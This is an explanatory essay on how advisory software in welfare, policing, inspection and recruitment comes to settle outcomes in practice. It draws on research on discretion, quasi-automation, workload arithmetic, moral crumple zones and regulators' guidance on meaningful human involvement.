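# How decision-support tools become de facto automated decisions

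## Decision support, automated decisions and the ground between them

Decision support is software that gives information or advice to a person who then decides. Welfare agencies use it to check claims, police forces use it to estimate whether a suspect will reoffend, and hospitals use it to suggest diagnoses. In a fully automated decision, software produces the outcome and nobody considers the individual case. A de facto automated decision falls between the two. A person formally makes or approves it, but a system's output settles the outcome in practice.

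A housing benefit claim illustrates the difference between decision support and automated decisions. A woman applies after losing her job in March. The agency's software compares her claim with a tax record that still shows last year's salary, and it returns an incorrect finding that she earns too much to qualify.

In one office, an official reads that finding next to the woman's dismissal letter. The dates do not fit, so the official phones her, confirms that the job has ended and grants the claim. In another office, the official opens a screen on which the software has already entered a refusal and drafted the letter. Sending the refusal takes one click, but changing it takes a written reason and a supervisor's agreement. With forty more claims waiting, the official sends it. In a third office, the software sends the refusal overnight, and a person reads the file only if the woman appeals.

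The pre-filled screen is formally decision support because an official signed, but the woman gets the same letter she would have got from the office with nobody in it. The official lacked effective discretion, which is a person's practical power to reach a different outcome, given the time, information and authority they have and the consequences they face. The default outcome, meaning what happens to a case if nobody intervenes, also matters. The overnight software refuses by default, and the pre-filled screen very nearly does, because agreeing takes a click and disagreeing takes a good part of the morning.

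Automation creep is the gradual move from decision support to de facto automated decisions, often with no formal change in who decides. Agencies can make this move without ever deciding to. They may add a pre-filled box to save typing, then a drafted letter, then a daily target set on the assumption that staff use both.

Automation bias, a narrower idea, is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. An official who has read the dismissal letter and still refuses because the software found too much income shows automation bias. If the official never had time to open the letter, the problem is lack of time, which training about bias will not fix.

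The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process becomes in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS does not call every recommendation tool an automated decision-maker, but it proposes a presumption that where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the organisation should supervise the tool as if it ran alone. One of its examples is HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but, the EDPS reports, frequently followed the tool. This at most suggests that they deferred to it, since an officer who weighs every case carefully will also often agree with a good tool.

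### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the common vocabulary for human involvement appears in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) calls a weapon "human-in-the-loop" if it selects targets and fires only on a human command, and "human-on-the-loop" if it acts under the supervision of an operator who can override it. A "human-out-of-the-loop" weapon acts with no human input. Usage was loose from the start. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" also included weapons under human supervision, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) points out.

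In *Automated decision-making*, Ivanov (2022) applies the distinction to decisions in general. He argues that leaving people out of the loop suits quick, standardised, frequent decisions where a mistake does little harm, and that complex decisions with serious ethical stakes need a person in or on the loop. Benefit claims fit neither description well, because they are frequent and standardised but a mistake can leave someone homeless. A bigger problem is that the official who phones and the official who clicks are both "in the loop", so the term does not distinguish between them. Engineers have finer scales, including one with ten levels. An appeal does not put anyone back in the loop. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, reserves "human oversight" for involvement throughout the decision-making process and calls a later reconsideration at the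 affected person's request "human review".

### From the street to the system

Scholars of public administration wrote about the discretion of junior officials long before software threatened it. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky argued that public employees who deal directly with citizens, such as welfare workers and police officers, make policy as well as carry it out. They have too much work for the time available and rules that don't fit individual cases exactly, so they develop routines to cope, and these routines become, in effect, the policy that citizens experience.

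*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers removed officials' discretion in large Dutch agencies. In its most telling case, student grants, officials had for decades decided who was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They also gave girls less than boys because girls could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

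The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print the officials' decisions. Printing standard letters required standard categories, which required a standard assessment, which required the same data from every applicant. Each step that the agency automated pushed it to formalise the step before. By the early 1980s the officials, still formally responsible, "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision, as with a pre-filled screen today. A new Student Finance Act matched the law to this practice in 1986 by setting out the assessment in detail. Form processors replaced the officials, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

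Bovens and Zouridis call the first arrangement a street-level bureaucracy and the second a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff work through templates and decision trees and are only partly involved in individual cases. In a system-level bureaucracy, staff no longer handle individual cases, apart from complaints and objections. Citizens or other agencies supply the data, software issues the decisions, and the software's designers matter most. Dutch traffic fines went through the same change much faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if a road sign had been missing. A 1990 reform moved the offences into administrative law, cameras supplied the evidence, and a central agency sent out fixed fines with no human intervention. The legislature made this change openly, so it was not creep, but in the case of the grants,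 practice was ahead of the law for years.

The two authors saw real gains in this, since software doesn't take into account whether an applicant came by car, as an official looking out of the window might. But in their account, discretion moved to the people who turn vague legal terms into code. For example, the designers of the grants system wrote one interpretation of the travel-expense rules into the software, and an administrative court rejected it.

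The account rests on two cases from one country and is meant only for agencies that process thousands of cases under if-then rules. It leaves open whether the same holds for teaching, nursing and policing. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) returns to the question with newer Dutch cases. Software decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. The paper also cites a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that operational staff in such agencies kept some room for interpretation that the technology had hidden but not removed. Staff can still influence a result through the information they choose to enter. A decision logged as automated may therefore rest on an official's choice of inputs, so official records can mislead in both directions.

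### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) gave the name "quasi-automation" to the use of people as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated system. His concern is partly legal. Special rules for automated decisions tend to apply only where no human takes part, so an organisation can avoid them by adding one. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, he described a process that looks automated except that somebody looks it over for "three to five seconds".

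Wagner examines three cases, and the evidence for them is uneven. The strongest quantitative evidence concerns drivers of partly self-driving cars. Studies he cites found that drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control, which is longer than most emergencies allow. The law still treats the driver as in charge and responsible for what goes wrong.

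Police at borders use software that scores air passengers from their booking records and social media data. Officers may in theory ignore a flag, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, partly because each search also helps calibrate the software. He bases this on conversations with people who know the practice and on an estimate that an EU border guard has 12 seconds to judge each traveller, but he has no count of ignored flags. The last case is Facebook's outsourced content moderation in the 2010s. Low-paid workers had a few seconds per item, one algorithm chose which complaints reached them, and another checked their answers for consistency.

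Wagner draws seven signs of quasi-automation from these cases: little time, low qualifications for the task, heavy personal liability, poor support, a person who must adapt to the system, missing information, and too little power to change the result. He adds, on the last sign, that an operator who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably lacks agency. That inference is too quick, because an operator would also rarely disagree with an accurate tool. The other signs are more useful, since an outsider can check most of them without knowing how good the tool is.

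### Four conditions for a real human decision

Wagner's list overlaps heavily with regulators' later guidance, and four conditions matter most. A person really decides only if they have the authority to depart from the tool's output, have information from outside the tool, have enough time to use that information, and face no penalty for disagreeing.

Authority is the oldest of these in European guidance. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that the reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision", a phrase that Wagner adopts in part. The EDPS asks in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) whether the reviewer's task description states the power to override the system, that is, to make a decision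 that departs from its output.

Most guidance asks only that the reviewer see all relevant information. Independence is a stricter requirement, and the housing claim shows why it is needed. If the screen shows only the tax record, the official can check the arithmetic but will never learn that the job ended. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) comes close to this requirement when it suggests letting the reviewer ask the affected person questions. It also calls for sufficient time and a reasonable workload, and the EDPS checklist calls for a maximum quota per shift.

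Penalties for overriding a tool are harder to see from outside. The EDPS observes that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding one that turns out to have been right. The Global Privacy Assembly therefore wants organisations to judge reviewers on whether they did the task diligently, whatever the outcome of the case.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), whom the EDPS follows, offer a rival list: means to intervene, relevant information, agency and "fitting intentions", meaning a reviewer's own commitment to reducing risk. Intentions matter, but they are hard to observe and change with circumstances. The EDPS's own example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by matching tax data against reported income. The EDPS traces the staff's misdirected intentions to management's targets. The time reviewers have and the penalties they face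 capture most of this influence, and a researcher can document both.

Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm at Poland's public employment service sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

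The four conditions are for establishing who decides, not whether the decision is good. Officials with ample discretion can still decide badly, as the Dutch officials who docked girls' grants did. Meeting all four conditions also doesn't guarantee independent judgment, because automation bias can still lead a reviewer to follow a wrong output. The conditions provide a common set of questions to ask about every case, inquiry and experiment in the following sections.

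### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical work such as Bovens and Zouridis's explains how creep could happen and where to look for it, but not how common it is. Public inquiries can question staff and read internal messages, so they are the best source on how an instruction or target passed from management to front-line staff. But they follow disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often creep happens. Court and audit records are similarly selective, because someone had to sue or an auditor had to choose the programme, though an audit that samples files can measure errors.

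Workload data is cruder, but it can sometimes show that officials had too little time for a proper review. An official who approves 60 cases in a seven-hour day has at most seven minutes for each on average. Having more time doesn't prove that an official reviewed the case. Field observation provides some of the missing evidence by recording what staff do with the tool's output, but it usually covers only a few offices, and the staff know they are being observed.

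Override logs can easily mislead because they show how often officials override a tool, not whether they were right to do so. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and officials override 50. The override rate, the share of all outputs that officials override, is 5%. If they overrode exactly the wrong outputs, their error-catching rate, the share of wrong outputs that they override, is 100%. If only 5 of the 50 overrides hit a wrong output, the error-catching rate is 10%, and officials have also spoiled 45 correct results. The log shows 50 overrides in both cases. The EDPS checklist accordingly lists error detection and override frequency as separate measures.

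Experiments can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors, because the researcher knows which outputs are wrong. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestion was incorrect. But experiments usually leave out the queue of cases, the supervisor and the targets that reviewers have at work. The Global Privacy Assembly suggests testing reviewers under those conditions by inserting deliberately wrong decisions into the live workflow and seeing whether they notice. Pilots of AI drafting tools, the newest source of evidence, take place in real offices, but measuring the minutes saved doesn't show whether staff are checking the output faster or checking it less.

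Legal texts define what a human decision must contain, but offices may not meet that definition in practice. Since February 2026, UK data protection law has treated a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement" (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018, as amended). In May 2026 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), noted evidence of inconsistent practice on this point in its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026). It had already asked more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools. The ICO found that employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman in *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

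## How an advisory tool comes to settle outcomes

Automation creep can happen through seven mechanisms: throughput targets, the removal of verification steps, defaults that take effect if nobody acts, a burden of proof that shifts to the affected person, input forms with no room for what the worker knows, extra work or blame for disagreeing with the tool, and the loss of the skill to judge without it. Several can operate in the same office, but each works differently, and removing one may leave the others in place.

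### Targets and the time to check

A throughput target is a required number of cases per worker or per period, or a time limit per case. Offices set such targets long before they had decision-support software. With the software, workers can agree with an output quickly, but checking it takes as long as ever, so a higher target mainly reduces the time they spend checking.

When officials accept most of a tool's outputs, the average case takes less time, and managers may respond by raising caseload targets or leaving vacancies unfilled. Officials can then meet their targets only by accepting nearly every output. They check less and so find fewer errors, and managers may take the lack of reported errors as a sign that the tool works well and that staff can handle still more cases. Managers are especially likely to miss the decline in checking if they look only at the quantity of work, as Zouridis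 and colleagues say managers in highly automated agencies do.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly the time runs out. Suppose an officer has 390 minutes a day for casework, accepting an output takes 5 minutes and checking one takes 40. If the officer handles n cases and checks k of them, the work fits into the day only if

5(n − k) + 40k ≤ 390, or k ≤ (390 − 5n) / 35.

With 9 cases a day, the officer can check them all. With 30 cases, the officer can check at most 6 (20%), and with 60, at most 2 (3%). With 72 or more, there is no time to check any.

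Suppose that 10% of the outputs are wrong, that the officer picks cases to check at random, and that every check finds and corrects any error. At 30 cases a day, 8% of the final decisions are wrong, and at 60 cases, about 9.7% are. The error rate rises only slightly because the officer was already missing four errors in five, but the number of wrong decisions rises from 2.4 a day to 5.8. The officer's overrides fall from about three a week to one, so a manager who watched only the overrides would think the tool had improved.

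Officers don't usually have to choose cases at random. They may know that the software often goes wrong when someone has just lost a job, and check those cases first. The table shows the share of final decisions that are wrong when officers check at random, when they target well enough that 30% of the outputs they check are wrong, and when they target perfectly, checking the wrong outputs first.

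| Cases a day | Checks possible | Random checking | 30% of checked outputs wrong | Perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| 60 | 2 | 9.7% | 9% | 6.7% |

Knowing which cases to check helps a lot at 30 cases a day but much less at 60, because two checks can correct at most two of the six errors. Targeting also takes time. If sorting adds one minute per case, the officer with 30 cases can still do six checks, but the officer with 60 has half an hour left after sorting and accepting, which is too little for even one check.

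The model overstates how well human review works, because real checks miss some errors and occasionally change a correct result to a wrong one. It also treats the 40 minutes as fixed, although an agency could change it.

### Missing checks, defaults and the burden of proof

A verification step compares a system's output with independent evidence before anyone acts on it. Before software arrived, agencies had their own checks to restrain officials who might misuse their discretion. According to Bovens and Zouridis, Dutch municipal social services used to send welfare workers' decisions to legal staff for advance review, and elsewhere a superior had to sign. A second reader might also have noticed a wrong fact, such as an outdated salary, but an agency can easily conclude that these checks are redundant once software applies the rules identically to everyone.

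A check can also disappear because everyone assumes somebody else has done it. The Dutch tax authority's income figures go into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested schemes. Zouridis and colleagues give an estimate of 3.5 million people who pay wage tax without having to file a return, and whose figures enter the database automatically. An official at one of the other agencies may see an income figure without seeing a payslip.

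A default takes effect when nobody intervenes. When a Dutch child turns 6 or 12, the software changes the child benefit, and the parents don't receive the underlying decision unless they ask for it. This does little harm, because a birthday is easy to establish. The same design is riskier where the facts are in doubt. If a recommendation to stop a payment takes effect after 14 days unless a caseworker blocks it, the caseworker is formally the one who decides. But a case that nobody opens ends the same way as one that somebody read and approved, and the record may not distinguish between them. The choice of default also determines who is harmed by a staff shortage, since a backlog costs the agency money if payments continue until review and leaves claimants without payment if they don't.

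The burden of proof can shift to the person affected without any change in the law. When the software finds a discrepancy, the agency writes to the person and invites a correction. The person must then work out what is wrong, find the documents and submit them in the right form before a deadline. If they don't reply, the agency treats the finding as confirmed, although no official has weighed any evidence.

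Pre-filled tax returns are a mild example of an advisory tool settling outcomes. Dutch citizens need only check the figures and sign. This is convenient for someone with one employer who has kept their payslips, but much less so for someone whose former employer has closed, or who can't use the online forms, like the carpenter in Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*. A low rate of objections is therefore weak evidence that a tool's findings are right, since some people will have given up rather than checked and agreed.

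### What staff can enter, and what it costs to disagree

Dutch grants officials sometimes had to estimate the income of parents who ran small shops and kept poor accounts. An official who does this in conversation can remember that the result is a guess. But an electronic form requires a number, and once entered, that number looks as reliable as a salary reported by an employer.

Forms in general exclude knowledge in a similar way. Designers provide fields for the circumstances they foresee. When a worker learns something for which there is no field, the software calculates without it, and the next person to open the file can't tell that anything is missing. If the housing form accepts only annual income, an official who has the dismissal letter still has nowhere to enter it. Some will type in whatever figure produces the result they think is right. Workers also learn less when they never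 meet the applicant. *Automating street-level discretion* (Northcott, 2025), a systematic review, lists the loss of face-to-face contact among the ways that technology changes discretion.

Sometimes the procedure itself discourages people from disagreeing with a tool. In 2018 the Dutch food and product safety authority began to introduce INSPECT, a system for inspectors who visit places such as slaughterhouses, restaurants and farms. Inspectors entered their observations, and the system produced a verdict on whether the business had complied, which could include a fine. Inspectors could depart from the verdict only with a supervisor's permission (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021, *Automation and discretion*). Rules like this deter favouritism, but they also make disagreeing slower than agreeing, which gives busy inspectors a reason to accept the verdict in any case that isn't clear-cut.

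The fear of blame that the EDPS describes also encourages officials to follow the tool, since an official who follows a wrong output can at least blame the software. Officials who think an output is probably wrong may still let it stand, because overriding it is certain to mean extra work for them and the benefit goes to someone else.

### Losing the skill to judge

The best evidence on skill loss comes from aviation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reviews research that found that skills atrophy when automation takes over a task, and that pilots' situational awareness generally declines as automation increases.

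In an office, the same process would take years. Experienced officials assess fewer cases from scratch, and new recruits never learn how. When an output looks odd, fewer people can work out the right answer, and those who try take longer. If a check takes 60 minutes instead of 40, the officer with 60 cases a day can do one check instead of two. Calo and Citron, cited in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), extend the argument to whole agencies, which they think lose the expertise that justified giving them their powers.

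The comparison with pilots is limited because a pilot must act within seconds, whereas an official can look up a rule or ask a colleague. Skill loss is plausible in offices, but the aviation findings don't establish how fast it happens there or how much it matters.

### The moral crumple zone

When one of these arrangements fails, people want to know who was responsible, and the person who signed is easy to find. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

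Her earliest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The designers had not given the control room a direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters that clogged that morning. Yet within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

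Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

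Certification rules made pilots more likely to be blamed. Under the American standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be at fault under those rules. A signature on a benefit decision can have the same effect, because it records that a person had the chance to intervene, even if they had no real chance to do so.

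Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the aftermath of sudden, well-publicised accidents. She draws this from the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s but did not create a moral crumple zone. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already faulted the manufacturer.

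This limits how far the idea applies to benefit offices, where wrong decisions harm people one at a time and may take years to come to light. Blame may then fall on the claimant, whom the agency accuses of misreporting. Elish's evidence also concerns public perceptions, chiefly in the United States, and she does not address legal liability. Wagner argues that people with little control should not carry much liability. He points to EU aviation rules that protect front-line staff from punishment for honest mistakes in line with their training, though not for gross negligence.

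Lawmakers sometimes create the conditions for a crumple zone while trying to prevent harm. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker worries about what an algorithm can't do and adds a person to make up for it, as if the strengths of the two would combine. But combining them creates new problems, such as handovers and divided attention, and the policymaker may never have decided what the person is supposed to do. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, providing accountability and slowing things down. One person can't necessarily do all three, and an officer with 60 cases a day can't correct errors.

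### Whether digital tools narrow or widen discretion

Some scholars think technology often gives front-line staff more room to act. Buffat (2015) reviewed the debate in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* and named its two sides. The "curtailment thesis" is that technology reduces or removes front-line discretion, and the "enablement thesis" is that it gives workers and citizens additional resources.

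In the workload model, a tool can also enable officials to use their own judgment more. Suppose the housing official's screen also showed last month's payroll records, so that a check took 15 minutes instead of 40. The officer with 60 cases could then check 9 of them instead of 2, and the officer with 30 could check 24. The records would also give officials evidence to show a supervisor when they wanted to make an exception.

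Several studies find that staff keep some control. Snow interviewed front-line officials about algorithmic tools for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined the tool with their own judgment. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) report that digital systems gave front-line workers more information about people's situations, but the workers used the tools only in part and preferred their traditional relationship with clients. Ranerup's *Digital discretion* describes a 2017 study by Busch, which found that factors such as the complexity of the cases and the caseworkers' skills as advocates kept technology from unduly influencing discretion in a Norwegian court.

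De Boer and Raaphorst tested the curtailment thesis by surveying 549 Dutch inspectors, 82 of whom worked with INSPECT. Those who used it reported slightly less discretion and a slightly stricter, more rule-bound style. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they also reported taking more account of the opinions of others, such as colleagues. The reported loss of discretion did not explain either change in style.

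This is weak evidence for curtailment. The effects were small, and the one on perceived discretion missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Inspectors were not assigned to INSPECT at random, so differences between their fields of work may explain some of the gap. The survey also measured discretion with a single question, on whether the enforcement policy felt like a harness, which is more about the policy than the software. Still, the result may also be a problem for interview studies like Snow's, because if software can change how people decide without making them feel less free, their own accounts can't establish whether they or the software determine the outcome.

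*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on child protection in the United States, avoids this problem by using case records from 2010 to 2023. It compares outcomes before and after agencies adopted predictive screening, with other agencies as a control. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share that confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially. The paper's explanation is that workers under time pressure default to the algorithm's recommendation and stop analysing cases themselves. That fits the throughput mechanism well, but the records don't show what the workers were thinking. The fall could also reflect a change in which families the agencies investigated, or in how much evidence they required.

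The two theses are easier to reconcile than their names imply. In *Digital discretion*, a review of 44 articles, Busch and Henriksen suggest that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. The Dutch grants system fits this pattern, since its software stopped officials from acting on their prejudices but also from phoning students. A tool that supplies independent evidence should widen staff discretion if they have time to read it, but the same tool probably narrows their discretion if they have a target of 60 cases a day and need permission to override it.

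### Drift and deliberate removal

Governments sometimes remove human judgment on purpose. *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation* describes a Danish government plan to standardise laws, and to limit or remove discretion where possible, so that software could manage cases. Critics of discretion had complained that social workers' decisions looked subjective and random. Because such a plan is explicit, opponents can read it, legislators can amend it, and the rules for automated decisions clearly apply to the result.

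Unplanned drift leaves no record like the law a legislature passes when it openly removes officials' discretion. When an agency raises officials' targets, the minutes of the meeting may mention only the new target. Officials remain responsible on paper for decisions they no longer have time to make, and their signatures may keep the legal safeguards for automated decisions from applying. An agency can counter drift by restoring the missing time or check, but people who object to a legislature's open removal of discretion have to argue about the law itself.

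Drift can also become official policy later, as it did with the Dutch student grants. Some drift is hard to call unplanned. A manager who knows that a check takes 40 minutes and still sets a target of 60 cases a day has decided that most of them will go unchecked, even if the stated aim is productivity.

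## Why automation scales and official labels misdescribe practice

An agency can often say truthfully that a person approves every decision, even when its advisory tool now settles the outcomes. Engineers can describe such arrangements more exactly with a ten-level scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* for remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms.

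In their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could teach an arm to unscrew a nut, store the steps and run them again at the press of a button. If something went wrong, the operator could take over by pulling the control stick. The scale sets out the ways an operator and a computer can divide this kind of work.

| Level | What the computer does | What the operator does |
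|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the operator's instructions | Makes all the choices |
| 2 | Works out the options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Follows the suggestion or not |
| 4 | Selects an action | Carries it out or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the operator approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time | Can stop it |
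| 7 | Does the whole job | Always hears about it afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job | Hears about it on request |
| 9 | Does the whole job | Hears about it if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and does it | Hears about it if the computer so decides |

The scale leaves out how many actions are waiting for approval, what else the operator knows, and how hard it is to refuse. These factors matter less when the operator can refuse by pulling a control stick. The scale also covers only the operator and the computer, but a benefit decision affects a claimant, who is usually absent when it is made.

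### Two offices at the same level

Suppose two offices use the same software to recommend whether to stop a person's sickness benefit. Both are at level 5 because nothing happens until an officer approves. In one office, the officer has 9 cases a day, the full medical file and the authority to reject the recommendation. In the other, the officer has 60 cases a day, sees only the recommendation and a one-line reason, and needs a supervisor's permission to reject it. The first officer has time to check every case, while the second can check only two, based on the figures in the earlier workload model.

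A higher level of automation can even leave officials with more discretion. Another office might stop the benefit automatically after 14 days unless an officer objects, which would put it at level 6. If its officers have time to read every file before the deadline, a claimant is more likely to get a human decision there than from the officer with 60 approvals to give. The scale therefore doesn't reliably rank offices by how much their staff decide.

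The standard wording of level 6 has changed. In the 1978 version, the operator had "plenty of time" to stop the computer, but the better-known version, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, allows only a restricted time. For an official with a queue of cases, that difference could matter more than a move to the next level.

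As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Benefit officials often have too much to do, but they can also become moral crumple zones, taking the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over.

### The critics and the defence

The best-known official criticism of such scales came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the board recommended that the military stop using levels of autonomy because they focused designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. A single mission can also involve many functions, some delegated to the computer and some not, and the division can change from one phase to the next. The board wanted designers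 to state explicitly which functions are delegated and when.

Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argue that autonomy has more than one dimension. They distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to act without permission. Benefit software that assesses a claim, fills in a refusal and drafts the letter is highly self-sufficient. It is not self-directed, because it needs an official's permission to send the letter, but if officials always give permission, this restriction has little effect on the outcome.

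Kaber (2018), in *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling*, argues that levels-of-automation frameworks assume too much about how people will behave at a given level, and that engineers need better models of what operators actually do. His criticism carries some weight because he helped develop the approach.

Labels based on a tool's role in a decision also don't show how much of its output an official can check. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that a system classed as "suggesting" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. An official may be able to check the paragraphs against the file, but a bare score gives them almost nothing to check. Rystrøm and colleagues propose sorting systems by their technology, from hand-coded rules to AI agents. They accept that this must complement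 a study of the organisation, since the same software can have different effects in different places.

The scale's defenders can reply that it was a design aid, not a measure of discretion. Parasuraman and colleagues also anticipated part of the criticism. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. A benefit tool could rate high on analysis and low on choosing, which is more informative than a single number.

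*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) also provides experimental evidence that the level of automation matters. People performed a simulated control task in which work was divided between them and a computer in different ways. Performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. When the computer chose between the options, operators had a lower workload and understood the situation better, though performance improved only slightly.

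This is a good defence of the scale as a tool for designers, but the scale is less useful for establishing who decides benefit claims. Officials working at the same level of automation can have very different caseloads and face very different consequences for disagreeing with the tool. Even rating each stage separately doesn't show whether an official had time to open the file.

### Decisions made in several stages

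A single level is also hard to assign when a decision has several steps. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine this problem in the European rules on solely automated decisions. Software may settle some cases alone while a person properly considers the rest. An early automated step may also rule out outcomes that a later human reviewer, however careful, can't restore.

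Suppose 200 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a manager carefully reads the top 20 applications, rejects 15 and interviews 5. The other 180 applicants, 90% of the total, were rejected without anyone reading their applications. The manager doesn't appear to be rubber-stamping the software's recommendations, having rejected three-quarters of its picks, but reviewing only the top 20 can't correct an error that ranked a good candidate 90th.

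A human choice at the end therefore doesn't mean that a person considered every applicant. If two people apply for the same job on the same day, a tool may decide one application and a person the other.

### What British employers called decision support

Most of the employers that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, examined for *Meaningful human involvement* thought their automated recruitment tools only supported decisions. They generally required hiring managers to review candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select people for the next stage by hand. The ICO disagreed that the tools were only supporting decisions, because it frequently saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

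In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has access to everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, although the manager makes them. In another example, a recruiter gets a ranking from a tool but weighs every candidate's answers and has CVs to consult. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement.

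People also choose the weights that a tool gives to qualities such as adaptability. The ICO doesn't count this as enough human involvement, because it happens long before anyone applies and so can't change the result for a particular candidate.

The finding covers only the thirty-odd employers that the ICO questioned, and the regulator doesn't specify what percentage it means by "most". Its evidence that managers were unlikely to review low scorers is also weaker than a log of which applications they opened would be. But the employers had an incentive to present their oversight favourably, and they still couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

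### Public registers in Canada and the Netherlands

Some governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use, which could in principle correct misleading labels. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 organisations, and coded what each disclosed about the technology, the procedures around it and staff discretion. Government employees were the intended users of about 86% of the systems. The entries described technical capabilities and expected savings in some detail, but rarely explained how staff learned to interpret an output or recognise a failure.

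One system flags high-risk travellers and goods for Canada's border agency, using 28 banks of personal data. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or whether it triggers mandatory screening. Another system identifies employment insurance cases where a recalculation would change nothing. If staff skip those cases, the software has in effect decided them, even though its formal role is to help manage the workload.

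Some tools may not be listed at all. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, which Canada's immigration department uses in processing visas and permits, though they acknowledge that it may be listed under another name.

The study covers only the text of the register. Agencies may leave out things they do, such as thorough staff training, so an omission doesn't prove that a practice is missing. The coding also involved interpretation. One researcher coded the entries first, and the team resolved disagreements by discussion but didn't calculate how often independent coders would agree.

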